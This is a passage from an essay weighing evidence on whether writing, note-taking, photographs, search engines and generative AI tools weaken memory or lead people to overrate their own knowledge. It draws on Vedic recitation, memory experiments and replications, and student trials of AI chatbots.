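That goes too far, because there are exceptions. In 1970 Joel Sherzer taped a man reciting a long ritual formula for girls' puberty ceremonies among the Kuna, who live off the coast of Panama. Nine years later he returned with a transcript, and the same man matched it sound for sound. Somali poets compose in private, word by word, and then recite the poem or teach it to someone else. Their metre is so strict that few other words will fit. Ong, who reports both cases, thinks they are genuine but notes that nobody knew how long the Somali wording stayed fixed, or how many Kuna specialists shared the same version.

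These cases suggest that a tight form can help keep wording fixed, as a written text does. Rubin (2009), in *Oral Traditions as Collective Memories*, gives the example of the counting rhyme that begins "Eenie, meenie, miney, mo", which has stayed stable across the English-speaking world for over a century. Its metre and sound pattern leave hardly any room for substitute words. Talking Stories, a University of Oregon blog, makes the same point about limericks, where rhyme, rhythm and coarse humour narrow the choice of the next word.

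The hardest case for Hunter is the Vedas, the oldest sacred texts of India. Priests composed the hymns of the Rigveda, the earliest collection, probably between about 1500 and 1000 BC. Apart from the much older, undeciphered signs of the Indus Valley, the earliest firmly dated writing in India is from the third century BC. So either generations of priests passed on a very long text nearly unchanged for a thousand years without writing, or somebody fixed the wording later than tradition holds.

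Vedic teachers can check a pupil's wording without a written text. Pupils learn each verse straight through, and then in rearranged patterns. In one pattern, they recite neighbouring words forwards, backwards and forwards again (one-two, two-one, one-two), then move along by a word (two-three, three-two, two-three). A pupil who drops or swaps a word will usually break the pattern, and the teacher will hear it.

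Ong doubts that this settles the matter. He argues that nobody can show the patterns are older than the first written copies, and that people often sincerely claim a repetition was exact when recordings show it wasn't. He adds that the Vedic texts have many variants. But Jim Unger, commenting on Language Log's *The stupendous powers of memorization in the Indian tradition*, recalled the Sanskritist Stanley Insler telling students that nineteenth-century editors found only a dozen or so differences among their Vedic manuscripts. Ong and Insler may be describing different texts, since the Rigveda survives in practically one version and the other Vedic collections in several. The Rigveda also preserves grammar and musical accents that had vanished from ordinary Sanskrit. Reciters who loosely recomposed the hymns, as the Yugoslav singers did with their songs, would probably have modernised these.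 So the Rigveda is probably an exception to Hunter's rule, though this can't be confirmed without recordings from 800 BC.

Whichever side is right, the Vedic reciters owed their results to training. H. Krishnapriyan, another reader of Language Log, described how his grandfather taught him a Sanskrit thesaurus before he could read. Each lesson began with everything learned so far. The boys then recited each new line twice and repeated any mispronounced line until they had it right. They sat close enough to watch their grandfather's mouth, and he slapped them on the thigh for especially bad errors.

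India is also a difficult case for the claim that people stop practising memory once they can trust writing. The Sanskrit scholar Ludo Rocher, quoted in the same post, once heard a boy of five or six in Poona recite many stanzas of the *Bhagavadgita*. The boy couldn't read and didn't know Sanskrit, and his father planned to explain the meaning later. Rocher noted that Indians were still memorising in this way more than two thousand years after they could have relied on writing.

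### Trained memory among people with books

Educated people in medieval Europe also combined writing with heavy memorising. In *The Book of Memory* (1990), the literary historian Mary Carruthers argues that they regarded a trained memory as a mark of learning and good character, and used books largely to fill it. She describes the method that Hugh of St Victor, a twelfth-century teacher in Paris, gave to boys learning the Psalms. A boy imagined a row of numbered compartments and put the opening words of each psalm in its own compartment, then did the same for the verses within a psalm. Eventually he could recite them in order or backwards, or go straight to a verse by number. Hugh also told pupils to learn from the same copy every time, because the position of a line on the page and the shape and colour of its letters would help them recall it.

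This method relies on stable wording, numbers and a page to picture, so a singer without a text couldn't have used it. Its best practitioners had formidable memories. Carruthers repeats the report that Thomas Aquinas dictated to three or four secretaries at once on different subjects. That story comes from admirers who wanted him made a saint, and Aquinas would have been exceptional in any century. Hugh's instructions are better evidence because he wrote them for ordinary schoolboys.

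### Comparing people who read with people who don't

None of this measures memory capacity. In most places, comparing readers with non-readers also picks up the effects of school, because that is where people learn to read. In the 1970s the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole avoided this problem by studying the Vai of Liberia, and published the results as *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). The Vai have their own script, which a Vai speaker invented in the nineteenth century. People learned it at home from a friend or relative and used it for letters and records. Others learned to read Arabic in Qur'anic schools, largely by reciting scripture, and some learned English in government schools. Many adults couldn't read at all. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who read but hadn't gone to school with neighbours who didn't read.

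They gave several hundred adults tests of memory, reasoning and language. Vai-script readers did better on tasks close to what they did with the script, such as reading picture puzzles and explaining a game in a letter, but their memory was no better or worse in general. Schooling in English mostly made people better at explaining their answers. People who had studied the Qur'an did better on a memory test that started with one word and added another each round, to be recalled in order, much as pupils learn scripture. They had no such advantage when they could recall words in any order, so their advantage, like SF's with digits, was in the kind of recall they had practised.

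Daniel Wagner reached a similar conclusion in Morocco (*Memories of Morocco*, 1978). People from different backgrounds forgot at about the same rate, but the strategies they used to learn material varied with schooling and city life. Qur'anic students, despite years of memorising, did not have better memories in general.

Later studies compared adults who had never learned to read with literate adults from similar backgrounds. Alexandra Reis and Alexandre Castro-Caldas (1997) did this in Portugal, where some poor families had kept a daughter at home to look after the younger children. The women who couldn't read were worse at repeating made-up words and at remembering pairs of words that sounded alike, but about as good with real words and with pairs linked by meaning. In Brazil, Ricardo Nitrini and colleagues (2004) tested delayed recall in 51 healthy older people, 23 of them illiterate.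 The literate group did better with a list of words, but the two groups did about equally well with simple drawings of common objects. In India, Eleonore Smalle and colleagues (2019) compared 20 adults who could read with 20 who couldn't. The readers were better at repeating a spoken sequence straight away, but when one sequence recurred during the test, both groups learned it at about the same rate.

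These are small studies, and people who never went to school often differ from their neighbours in health and income, which would tend to lower their scores. The tests may also favour readers, which could hide some advantage that non-readers have. Ong doubts that anyone raised on school questions can write a fair test for people from a strongly oral culture, and a Yugoslav singer might well have been better than any Belgrade graduate at retelling an epic. But the drawings in Brazil were about as free of schoolwork as a test can be, and even there the people who had never learned to read did no better than readers, as they should have if Thamus was right.

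### The arts that writing displaced

Lord found that an oral poet who learned to read lost the ability to compose as he sang, because he acquired the idea of a fixed text that he ought to reproduce. Literacy arrived along with schools, newspapers and other entertainment, so Lord's fieldwork can't show how much of the decline in oral poetry was due to reading alone. His explanation is still persuasive, and it allows for a singer losing this skill without losing any memory capacity.

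Customs that kept many people practised at memorising also disappeared. Most schools in Europe and America no longer make children recite long passages, and most adults who attended them would be very bad at it. Friedrich Max Müller, the nineteenth-century editor of the Rigveda, thought that the memory of Europeans had been "systematically undermined for many generations". He was probably right if he meant the skill he admired in Indian reciters. If he meant the capacity, he had no measurements, and later comparisons give the claim little support. Nobody tested the Greeks before and after they adopted writing, so the evidence comes from living people, and it can't rule out a small effect.

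Refusing to write had its own cost, too. The druids' verses, which took some pupils twenty years to learn, are entirely lost.

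## Storing information outside the head: notes, photographs and search engines

Thamus's argument starts from the claim that people who trust writing stop making the effort to remember what it records. This is easier to test than the effects of a lifetime of writing, which comparisons between readers and non-readers look for. In a short experiment, psychologists can let people store information outside their heads, remove their access to it without warning, and test what they remember.

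*Cognitive offloading* means using something outside the head, such as a note or a device, to reduce mental work. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines it broadly enough to include both tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder.

If a woman keeps her sister's number in her phone instead of memorising it, that doesn't mean her memory has got worse. Not having to learn the number may even have helped her learn her new neighbours' names. There is good evidence that people often don't memorise what they expect to look up, and some evidence that saving one thing helps them learn the next. The evidence that their ability to remember declines is much weaker. Commentators often treat evidence for one of these effects as evidence for another.

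### Notes and lists that disappear

Eskritt and Ma (2014), in *Intentional forgetting*, used the card game Concentration, in which players turn over two face-down cards at a time to find matching pictures. They let 91 students see all 32 cards face up before the game. About half could write or draw anything that might help them win. Each of the others could only look, for as long as one of the note-takers had spent on notes, a little over three minutes on average. Then the experimenters turned the cards over, took the notes away and tested everybody.

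Students who took notes remembered what was on the cards about as well as students who didn't, but they remembered fewer of the locations. They had paid attention to the locations, since three quarters of them had drawn a grid of the cards. Eskritt and Ma think the note-takers didn't keep the locations in mind because these were harder to remember and were already on paper, but did keep the pictures in mind because they would need them to find things in their notes. It is also possible that drawing or naming a picture makes it easier to remember. Students without notes remembered more locations the longer they studied the cards, while spending longer on notes made no difference.

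Megan Kelly and Evan Risko (2019) found much the same effect with word lists. In their experiments, people studied lists that they expected to have in front of them at the test. When the list was missing, they recalled fewer words than people who had known they would have to rely on memory. The difference was mainly in the words at the start of the list, which people usually remember well because they keep repeating them to themselves. Both groups remembered the last few words about equally well. So people who expect to keep a list probably skip this repetition.

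In *Cognitive offloading reduces internal memory processing* (2026), adults and children aged 10 and 11 who expected to have a word list available recalled fewer words than those who relied on memory. They also reported using fewer strategies to learn the words. When the list was available, the children did as well as the adults, who otherwise remembered more. Burnett and Richmond (2026) combined many studies in *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading* and also found that people's scores on memory tasks differ less when they can offload. A teacher who allows notes in a test will therefore learn less about what each student remembers.

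Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?* that most of this work uses free recall, in which people have to produce the words with no hints. Someone who can't produce a word may still recognise it, so these tests could make the loss look worse than it is. But the note-takers in the card game also did worse when they only had to pick the right locations from four options.

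### Photographs in a museum

A camera records more than a note does and takes almost no effort to use. In *Point-and-Shoot Memories* (2013), Henkel led 27 students one at a time around an art museum and had each of them photograph 15 objects and only look at 15 others. The next day they correctly answered 55 percent of questions about the details of the photographed objects and 64 percent about the others. They also recognised slightly fewer of the photographed objects (88 percent against 91). When they had to list the objects from memory, though, photographing them made no difference.

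Taking the picture had used up 10 of the 30 seconds at each photographed object, which might explain the gap. So in a second experiment, Henkel gave 46 students 25 seconds to look at each object before they picked up the camera. The gap shrank, but students still remembered fewer details of the objects they photographed, 38 percent against 44. The gap disappeared when students had to zoom in on one part of the object, such as a statue's feet, and they then remembered the rest of the statue just as well as the feet. But students could say which of four rooms an object was in 74 percent of the time if they had only looked at it, and 45 percent of the time if they had zoomed in.

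Henkel suggests that people count on the camera to remember for them. If that fully explained the loss, it should disappear when people know they will never see the picture again. UC Santa Cruz (2018) describes a later study by its doctoral student Julia Soares and Benjamin Storm, in which some students used Snapchat, whose pictures vanish, and others deleted each photo after taking it. Both groups still remembered less of what they had photographed, and the loss was about as large as when students expected to keep the pictures. Relying on the camera to remember may therefore have little to do with the loss. Handling a camera may instead distract people, or make them feel they have already taken something in.

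Henkel also told the students what to photograph, whereas tourists choose for themselves. In *Photographic Memory*, Barasch, Diehl and colleagues (2017) let people take pictures freely. Those people recognised more of what they had seen than people without cameras, but remembered less of what they had heard. Taking pictures seems to shift attention towards whatever makes a good picture. I would not use the museum experiments as evidence for Thamus's claim, though articles often do.

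### The Google effect

The best-known experiments on offloading are the four in "Google Effects on Memory" (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), a paper in *Science* that had about 1,300 citations by October 2020. Some of its claims have held up much better than others.

In the first experiment by Sparrow and colleagues, students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour, red or blue, of words on a screen. A word already on someone's mind tends to distract them and slow them down. After hard questions, the students took an average of 712 milliseconds to name the colour of computer words and 591 for other words. After easy questions the gap was smaller, at 603 and 559 milliseconds. The researchers concluded that people who don't know an answer start thinking about computers.

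The next experiment comes closest to what Thamus said. Sixty people read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each one into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Those who expected it to be erased later recalled 31 percent of the statements, and those who expected it to be saved recalled 22 percent. The researchers had also asked half of each group to remember the statements, but this made no real difference. Among the people who were asked, those who expected erasure recalled 29 percent and those who expected saving recalled 19 percent.

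They then tested recognition with 28 people, who saw the statements again, half of them with a name or date altered. People correctly judged 93 percent of the statements they thought the computer had erased, 88 percent of those they thought it had saved, and 85 percent of those they thought it had saved in a named folder. These differences are much smaller than in free recall. People remembered which folder a statement was in only 23 percent of the time.

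In the last experiment, 32 people recalled the right folder for 49 percent of statements but only 23 percent of the statements themselves. Many readers concluded that people now remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself. The comparison wasn't fair, as Sparrow and colleagues admit. The folder question included a hint ("What folder was the statement about the ostrich saved in?"), and there were only a few folders to remember.

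They also argue that people remember the place mainly when they have forgotten the fact, but in their figures, remembering the fact seems, if anything, to go along with remembering the place. People recalled both the statement and its folder 17 percent of the time, and the statement alone 11 percent, so when they knew the fact they knew the folder in about 17 cases out of 28 (61 percent). When they had forgotten the fact, they knew the folder in about 30 cases out of 68 (44 percent).

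#### What failed to replicate

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from the two journals. When a paper contained several experiments, they chose the earliest one with a statistically significant treatment effect, which in this case was the colour-naming test. They ran it with 104 people, found no effect, and added more people for a total of 234. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an atlas of replications, the pooled result had a p-value of 0.45. If hard questions had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance 45 percent of the time.

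Sparrow objected that the replication differed from the original. The original participants had to hold a new six-digit number in mind for each word, while the replicators gave them one number for a whole block of words. The replicators also showed each word more than once and used some computer terms that had gone out of date since the original experiment in 2006. Camerer and colleagues answered that they had asked the original authors for materials and comments beforehand and got no reply. They also found that leaving out the later trials, in which words came up again, didn't change the result.

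In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, Hesselmann (2020) then repeated the test with Sparrow's corrections. He gave people a new number for each word, showed no word twice and used up-to-date terms such as WhatsApp. Among the 89 people in his main analysis, colour naming after hard questions took 821 milliseconds for computer words and 825 for other words. He noticed that Sparrow and colleagues had based their main test on four words, comparing Google and Yahoo with the brands Target and Nike, which left very little data per person. The original colour-naming effect probably wasn't real, or was too small for this method to detect.

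#### What survives

Neither Camerer's team nor Hesselmann tested whether people remember saved statements less well than erased ones. People now often say that the Google effect failed to replicate, and FORRT's entry could give that impression because it lists one replication of the paper and marks it as failed. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, tested this difference and found it when a practice round had shown people that saving worked. They found no sign of it when the practice round had shown that saving was unreliable. In a second experiment, the effect held up across ten trivia topics. The effort people make to remember therefore seems to depend on whether they trust the computer, and Thamus's argument depends on this being true. Lack of trust may also explain some failed replications, since participants have little reason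 to trust a stranger's computer in a laboratory.

*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, covering 30,889 people, and found a moderate average effect. I don't think the average means much. It combines measures of memory with measures of brain activity and of how confident people feel about their own minds. The individual results range from 0.85 standard deviations in one direction to 4.38 in the other, and an effect of 4.38 would mean that practically everyone in one group outscored practically everyone in the other. The meta-analysis also left out unpublished work, where studies that found no effect tend to end up.

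The name is misleading too. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out at the time that the experiments didn't involve the internet, and that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. The results from the card game and the word lists suggest this is right. These studies don't show that search engines have changed human memory. Search engines may do other harm, such as leading people to overrate what they know, but testing that takes a different kind of experiment.

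### Saving one thing to learn another

If people don't bother to rehearse what they have saved, they could spend the effort on something else. Stone and Storm tested this in three experiments, reported in a 2015 journal paper, *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*. In each round, a student studied a list of words in a file and then either saved the file or closed it without saving. She then studied a second list, counted backwards by threes for 20 seconds to prevent rehearsal, and recalled the second list. If she had saved the first file, she could reopen it before being tested on its words.

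Twenty students recalled 43 percent of a second list after saving the file containing the first, and 33 percent after not saving it. In the next experiment, half of the 48 students got an error message whenever they tried to reopen a saved file. Saving didn't help these students, who recalled 35 percent either way, while the others recalled 39 percent after saving and 30 percent after not saving. In the last experiment, with 40 students, saving an eight-word list raised recall of the next list from 30 percent to 44 percent. Saving a two-word list made no difference, because two words take little effort to keep in mind anyway.

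Researchers reproduced this benefit in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021). They also found that people remembered the saved words less well, as one would expect if people were moving effort from one list to the other. In *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset*, Fellers and Storm (2024) found that people can benefit from saving only part of a list.

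Eskritt and Ma found something similar in their card game. They had 36 students play five games in a row with the same deck, and let half of them make notes during the first four. Nobody had notes in the fifth. The students who had never used notes got worse after their first game, probably because they confused where the cards were now with where they had been before. In the fifth game they needed 22.6 turns on average to find all the pairs, while the former note-takers needed 18.5. (A computer with perfect memory needed about 8.5.)

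Storm argues, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, that saving helps because people can stop maintaining the old information and concentrate on the new. That fits the results, but the students had something new to learn immediately and were tested on it within a minute. Someone who saves an article to read later and goes back to scrolling frees the same effort but may gain nothing from it.

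### Whether the ability itself declines

None of these experiments could have shown that people get worse at remembering in general, because each ended within a session or a day. The former note-takers in the card game played better without notes than the students who had practised without them, but 25 minutes is far too short for anyone to lose a skill.

Storm does think there is a long-run risk. He told UC Santa Cruz that people who get used to Google retrieve things from their own memory less often, and so lose a chance to organise what they know. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) reports a similar concern from a new study, that people who rely on reminders may have less opportunity to learn how to remember future tasks on their own. Even if this is right, the headline overstates it, because someone who never practises a skill can miss out on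 improving without getting worse. The student SF, for example, would have stayed at seven digits if he had written them down.

Satellite navigation may be the best place to look for a real decline in ability, because many drivers have relied on it for years to do something they used to do themselves. Kazatchkova, Skorburg and Fiacconi (2026), in *How does offloading generative processes to ChatGPT impact learning and memory?*, treat it as well known that GPS can hinder spatial learning. This is easy to believe, since a driver who follows spoken directions across a town has little reason to learn its streets. But it only means that he hasn't learned those streets. To show a decline, researchers would have to find that drivers had become worse at learning new places.

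Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) came closer to testing that. They tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives did worse when they had to find their way without it. People with a poor sense of direction may simply use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because the heavy users didn't rate their sense of direction as any worse, though people can misjudge this. Three years later they retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most. With so few people, though, two or three unusual drivers could produce the whole pattern. A convincing test would randomly assign people to drive with or without GPS for a year or more, then have them all find their way around an unfamiliar town.

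## Mistaking access to knowledge for knowledge

Thamus expected readers to misjudge their own wisdom, much as drivers who rely on GPS may misjudge their sense of direction. Seneca, a Roman philosopher of the first century AD, described an extreme case in the twenty-seventh of his *Moral Letters*. Calvisius Sabinus was a rich man who wanted to seem learned, but his memory was so bad that he forgot the names of Ulysses, Achilles and Priam. In the translation on Roman Letters, he "hit upon this shortcut" and paid a great price for slaves who knew poetry by heart. One knew Homer, another Hesiod, and others the nine Greek lyric poets. According to the version in Sententiae Antiquae's *Buying Erudition* (2023), when he couldn't find the slaves he wanted, he had them trained.

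Seneca adds that Sabinus kept these slaves at his feet during dinner and asked them for lines to quote to his guests, but often got stuck halfway through one. He still believed he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. A hanger-on called Satellius Quadratus urged him to take up wrestling. Sabinus, who was thin, pale and sickly, replied that he could hardly keep himself alive. Satellius told him not to say that, since he owned so many healthy slaves.

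Sabinus knew very little Homer but thought he knew more. Only his overestimate is an *illusion of knowledge*, the gap between what people think they can do unaided and what they actually can. To measure it, someone could ask him how many of ten famous lines he could finish without his slaves' help, then test him without them. If he predicted eight and finished one, the gap would be seven lines. If he had predicted one, he would have had no illusion, even though he knew just as little Homer.

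To find out whether students mistake access to knowledge for knowledge, a study has to ask them what they can do without help and then test them without help. Sabinus could truthfully say that he could answer questions about Homer at dinner, because the slaves who knew Homer would be there. Similarly, a student who says she can explain photosynthesis may be including what she could look up on her phone. People also overrate themselves without any help, so to attribute students' overconfidence to AI, a study would have to compare them with similar students who didn't use it.

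### Searching online

In nine experiments reported in *Searching for Explanations* (2015), the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil tested whether people who use search engines make Sabinus's mistake. In the basic design, some people went online to confirm the details of an explanation, such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, although they had looked up nothing about clouds. They also chose more active brain scans when asked which would best match their own brain while answering. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding of it.

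Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that the original researchers never checked whether anybody could answer the questions. They measured how much people thought they knew, but not how much they did know. If people usually underrate what they know about clouds, the searchers' higher ratings could have been more accurate.

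Adrian Ward, a marketing professor at the University of Texas at Austin, tested this mistake more directly in eight experiments published in 2021. In the first, people answered ten general knowledge questions with or without Google and then rated their own memory. The Google users rated theirs higher (Reynolds, 2021, *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*, British Psychological Society). In the next experiment, people also predicted their scores on a later test without outside sources, and the Google users were again more optimistic. "We mistake the internet's knowledge for our own," Ward says in the World Economic Forum's *How can the internet change our perception of our own intelligence?* (2021), much as Sabinus mistook his household's knowledge for his.

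Ward's last experiment tested whether people could remember where their answers came from, instead of asking them to rate themselves. People answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia. They then saw the same questions mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* reports that the Google users made more mistakes, and more often credited their own memory with something they had looked up. Ward's explanation is that a quick search gives people the answer before they notice that they didn't know it. On Wikipedia they have to open an article and find the answer in it, which makes it more obvious where the answer came from.

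The self-ratings, though not the last experiment, could have another explanation. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* reports two experiments in which people who took a hard quiz lowered their estimates of their own knowledge, intelligence and memory. Ward's participants without Google had just taken a quiz and presumably missed some of the answers. Part of the difference could therefore come from these people lowering their opinion of themselves while the Google users kept theirs the same. This would be bad in a different way for someone who looks everything up, because she would rarely find out what she didn't know.

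#### Replications

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, reproduced the basic effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. In the last experiment, some people didn't search but saw a ready-made list of search results, with the usual snippets, before they read the explanations. They became as confident as the people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh think that seeing the results first makes the full text feel familiar, and that people mistake this familiarity for knowledge. If so, the illusion doesn't require the internet, and students who skim a chapter summary before reading the chapter might also overestimate how well they can explain it.

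Mattes and Pieschl measured how much people overestimated their answers, which Fisher's team had not done. They gave 166 people 15 minutes to answer a question such as "Why does Swiss cheese have holes?" in their own words, once with the internet and once without. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after writing, and two raters who didn't know who had used the internet scored the answers. Before writing, people overestimated their answers by 0.60 points when they could go online and by 0.25 when they couldn't. After writing, they overestimated them by 0.55 and 0.25.

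These differences are small (less than 0.2 SD), and Mattes and Pieschl tested only for a difference in the direction they expected. A test for a difference in either direction would give about a 6 percent chance of a gap at least this large if the internet made no difference. Participants were also judging answers they had written with internet access, so the result is about people overrating their assisted work, not what they could do alone.

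The inflated confidence may also spread less than Fisher's team thought. When 184 people answered two unrelated sets of questions, using the internet raised their confidence about the set they were working on, but not about the next set.

Two studies found no effect of searching on how people rated themselves. In *The Influence of Feeling-of-Knowing on Metacognitive Processes in the Digital Media Environment*, Lew and Flanagin (2024) first asked 249 people in one study and 268 in the other to answer trivia questions from memory. Some could then search for the answers they had missed, some were given those answers, and the rest got neither. The three groups did not differ in how they rated their memory, their thinking or their skill at finding information in either study.

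In the larger study, a *feeling of knowing*, the sense that one knows an answer but can't recall it, mattered much more. People who mostly had this feeling about the questions they missed expected to get 72 percent right on another quiz without a search engine, compared with 52 percent for people who mostly lacked it. The gap may have been justified, since some people know more trivia than others, but the participants never took a second quiz that could have tested their predictions.

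Searching may have made no difference here because everybody in these two studies had already tried and failed to answer the questions, so they had fresh evidence of what they didn't know. An earlier experiment by the same researchers supports this. Flanagin and Lew (2022), in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, told 61 people to search for each answer immediately, 58 to think for a few seconds and then search, and 59 to type an answer to every question, or say they had none, before searching for any. The last group rated their own thinking lower and expected to do worse on a future quiz. Thinking for a few seconds made no such difference.

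Similarly, Mattes and Pieschl found that people judged their own answers more accurately after seeing the scoring scheme, which made clear that a good answer had to explain how the parts of a process depend on one another. Both results fit Thamus's complaint that the pupils read "without instruction". A teacher who asks pupils for an answer before they open the book, and tells them what a good answer contains, probably corrects their view of how much they know as well as the answer itself.

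### The feeling of learning

People can also underestimate how much they have learned. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to either a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or a class where they worked on problems themselves. Both classes covered the same content with the same handouts. The students who worked on problems learned more but felt they had learned less.

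According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students who heard the lecture agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", and wished all their physics courses were taught that way. The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same result, and almost 150 Harvard undergraduates took part. Deslauriers and colleagues think students take the effort of working through problems as a sign that they are learning badly. A polished lecture is easy to follow, which students take as a sign that they could explain the subject themselves.

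It isn't clear how general this is. A survey analysis, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, found the same pattern in how much students felt they had learned. About 68 percent of those in classes with a lot of group activity said they had learned a great deal, against 77 percent in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, medical students felt they learned more in the active session. The researchers suggest that people who already have a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. The difference in content could also explain the result.

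If students judge their learning by how easy it felt, generative AI should mislead them badly, because it makes almost any assignment easier. Two randomized trials asked students to estimate how much they had learned, and the results differed.

### What students in AI trials thought they had learned

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found that students at a Turkish high school who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students who used only their books and notes, but 17 percent worse on the unassisted exam. Bastani and colleagues write that these students used the chatbot to get and copy solutions, and did not perceive "any reduction in their learning or subsequent performance". A third group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. According to Dolan (2026), in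 *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, the hint group thought they had done significantly better than the others, but their exam scores only matched those of the students without AI.

Both groups overestimated their learning. Students who used the ordinary chatbot learned less but rated their learning the same, while those who used the hint version learned the same amount but rated their learning higher. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, reports that even high achievers were too optimistic, while teachers tended to be too worried and to dismiss the advantages of AI.

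Failing to notice the loss is understandable. A student who gets 50 on an exam can't know that she would have got 60 if she had practised from the textbook. She could have noticed that she had copied the answers, but homework that is finished and mostly right doesn't feel like a warning.

The other trial, at Middlebury College in Vermont, had nearly the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI, and then tested them unaided. Students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher straight away and 3.9 points higher a week later, although chance could more easily explain the later difference. Yet both groups' ratings of their own knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount. On a scale from 0 to 10, students without AI went from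 about 1.6 before studying to 4.8 after. The AI group also rated the task about 11 percent more enjoyable, which suggests that an easy and pleasant task isn't enough to create an illusion of knowledge.

| Group, compared with students who had no AI | Own estimate of learning | Unassisted test |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, ordinary chatbot | About the same | 17 percent lower |
| Turkey, chatbot that gave hints | Higher | About the same |
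| Middlebury, straight after studying | About the same | 7.2 points higher |
| Middlebury, a week later | About the same | 3.9 points higher |

Contractor and Reyes also had students guess their scores just after the second test. Students guessed about 37 percent whether or not they had used AI, but the average score was 51 percent. The low guesses don't necessarily show that students underrated their knowledge, because the questions were multiple choice and students may have counted only the answers they were sure of. If each question had four options, a student who knew 37 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would get about 53 percent.

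Students who had worked without AI were much less accurate about what it would have done for them. They thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect of 3.9 points. Some of them may have imagined using ChatGPT during the test, in which case 25 points would be a reasonable guess. Students who had been allowed to use AI thought it had raised their scores by 3.0 points, which is close to the measured effect. Their accuracy may also be partly luck, since about 30 percent of them never used the AI and could correctly answer that it had made no difference. This group guessed that AI had raised other students' scores by 11.2 points.

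Together, the trials are better evidence that students can't tell how AI affects their learning than that it makes them conceited. Students in Turkey didn't notice that AI had hurt their learning, and students in Vermont didn't notice that it had helped. These results don't contradict each other, because the trials differed in subject, students' ages and tools. Neither trial followed students for long enough to show whether years of using AI change how people see themselves. The search experiments were all brief too, and they don't show that the internet has made a generation overrate itself.

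The trials make it hard to rely on students' own judgments of whether AI helps or harms their learning. Two thirds of American teenagers who use AI say it helps them understand their schoolwork. They may be learning more, like the Middlebury students, or less, like the Turkish students, and both would probably feel much the same to them.

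## Doing a task well and learning from it

Students who can't feel how much they are learning can't reliably judge it by how well their practice is going either. People can learn a lot while they seem to be making no progress, and some kinds of help make practice go better but leave people less able to do the task later. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments that show both.

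In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that always found food at the end made the fewest errors, and rats that never found any made the most. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. Until then they made as many errors as the rats that never got any, but afterward they immediately improved and did about as well as the rats that had found food from the start. They had been learning the maze without food, but it didn't show in their errors until they had a reason to get to the end.

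Homework help raises the opposite possibility, that students do well in practice but learn little. In a 1968 experiment, people practised following a target with a joystick, some of them while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better during training and shortly afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group were no better than people who had only watched. Similarly, cricketers who trained in a harness that corrected their bowling technique bowled better in the short term, but had no lasting advantage over those who trained without it.

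### Words people produce and words they read

Following a target is very different from writing an essay, but researchers have found something similar with verbal material. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested whether people remember a word better if they produce it themselves. Earlier tests had often let people choose their own words, which made the comparison unfair because people may choose words they would remember easily anyway.

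Slamecka and Graf got around this by making the answers predictable. A student who knew that the rule was synonyms might see the word "rapid" and the letter "f" on a card and say "fast". Other students read both words from the card, so everybody said the same words aloud. In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 cards with five kinds of rule, such as opposites and rhymes, and then tried to pick out the words they had said from sets of three. The students who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident about their choices.

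The effect also appeared when the same students produced some words and read others, and it made no difference whether they had been warned about the test. In the last experiment, students went through 66 rhyming pairs five times, with a test after each round. On average they recalled 68 percent of the words they had produced and 61 percent of those they had read.

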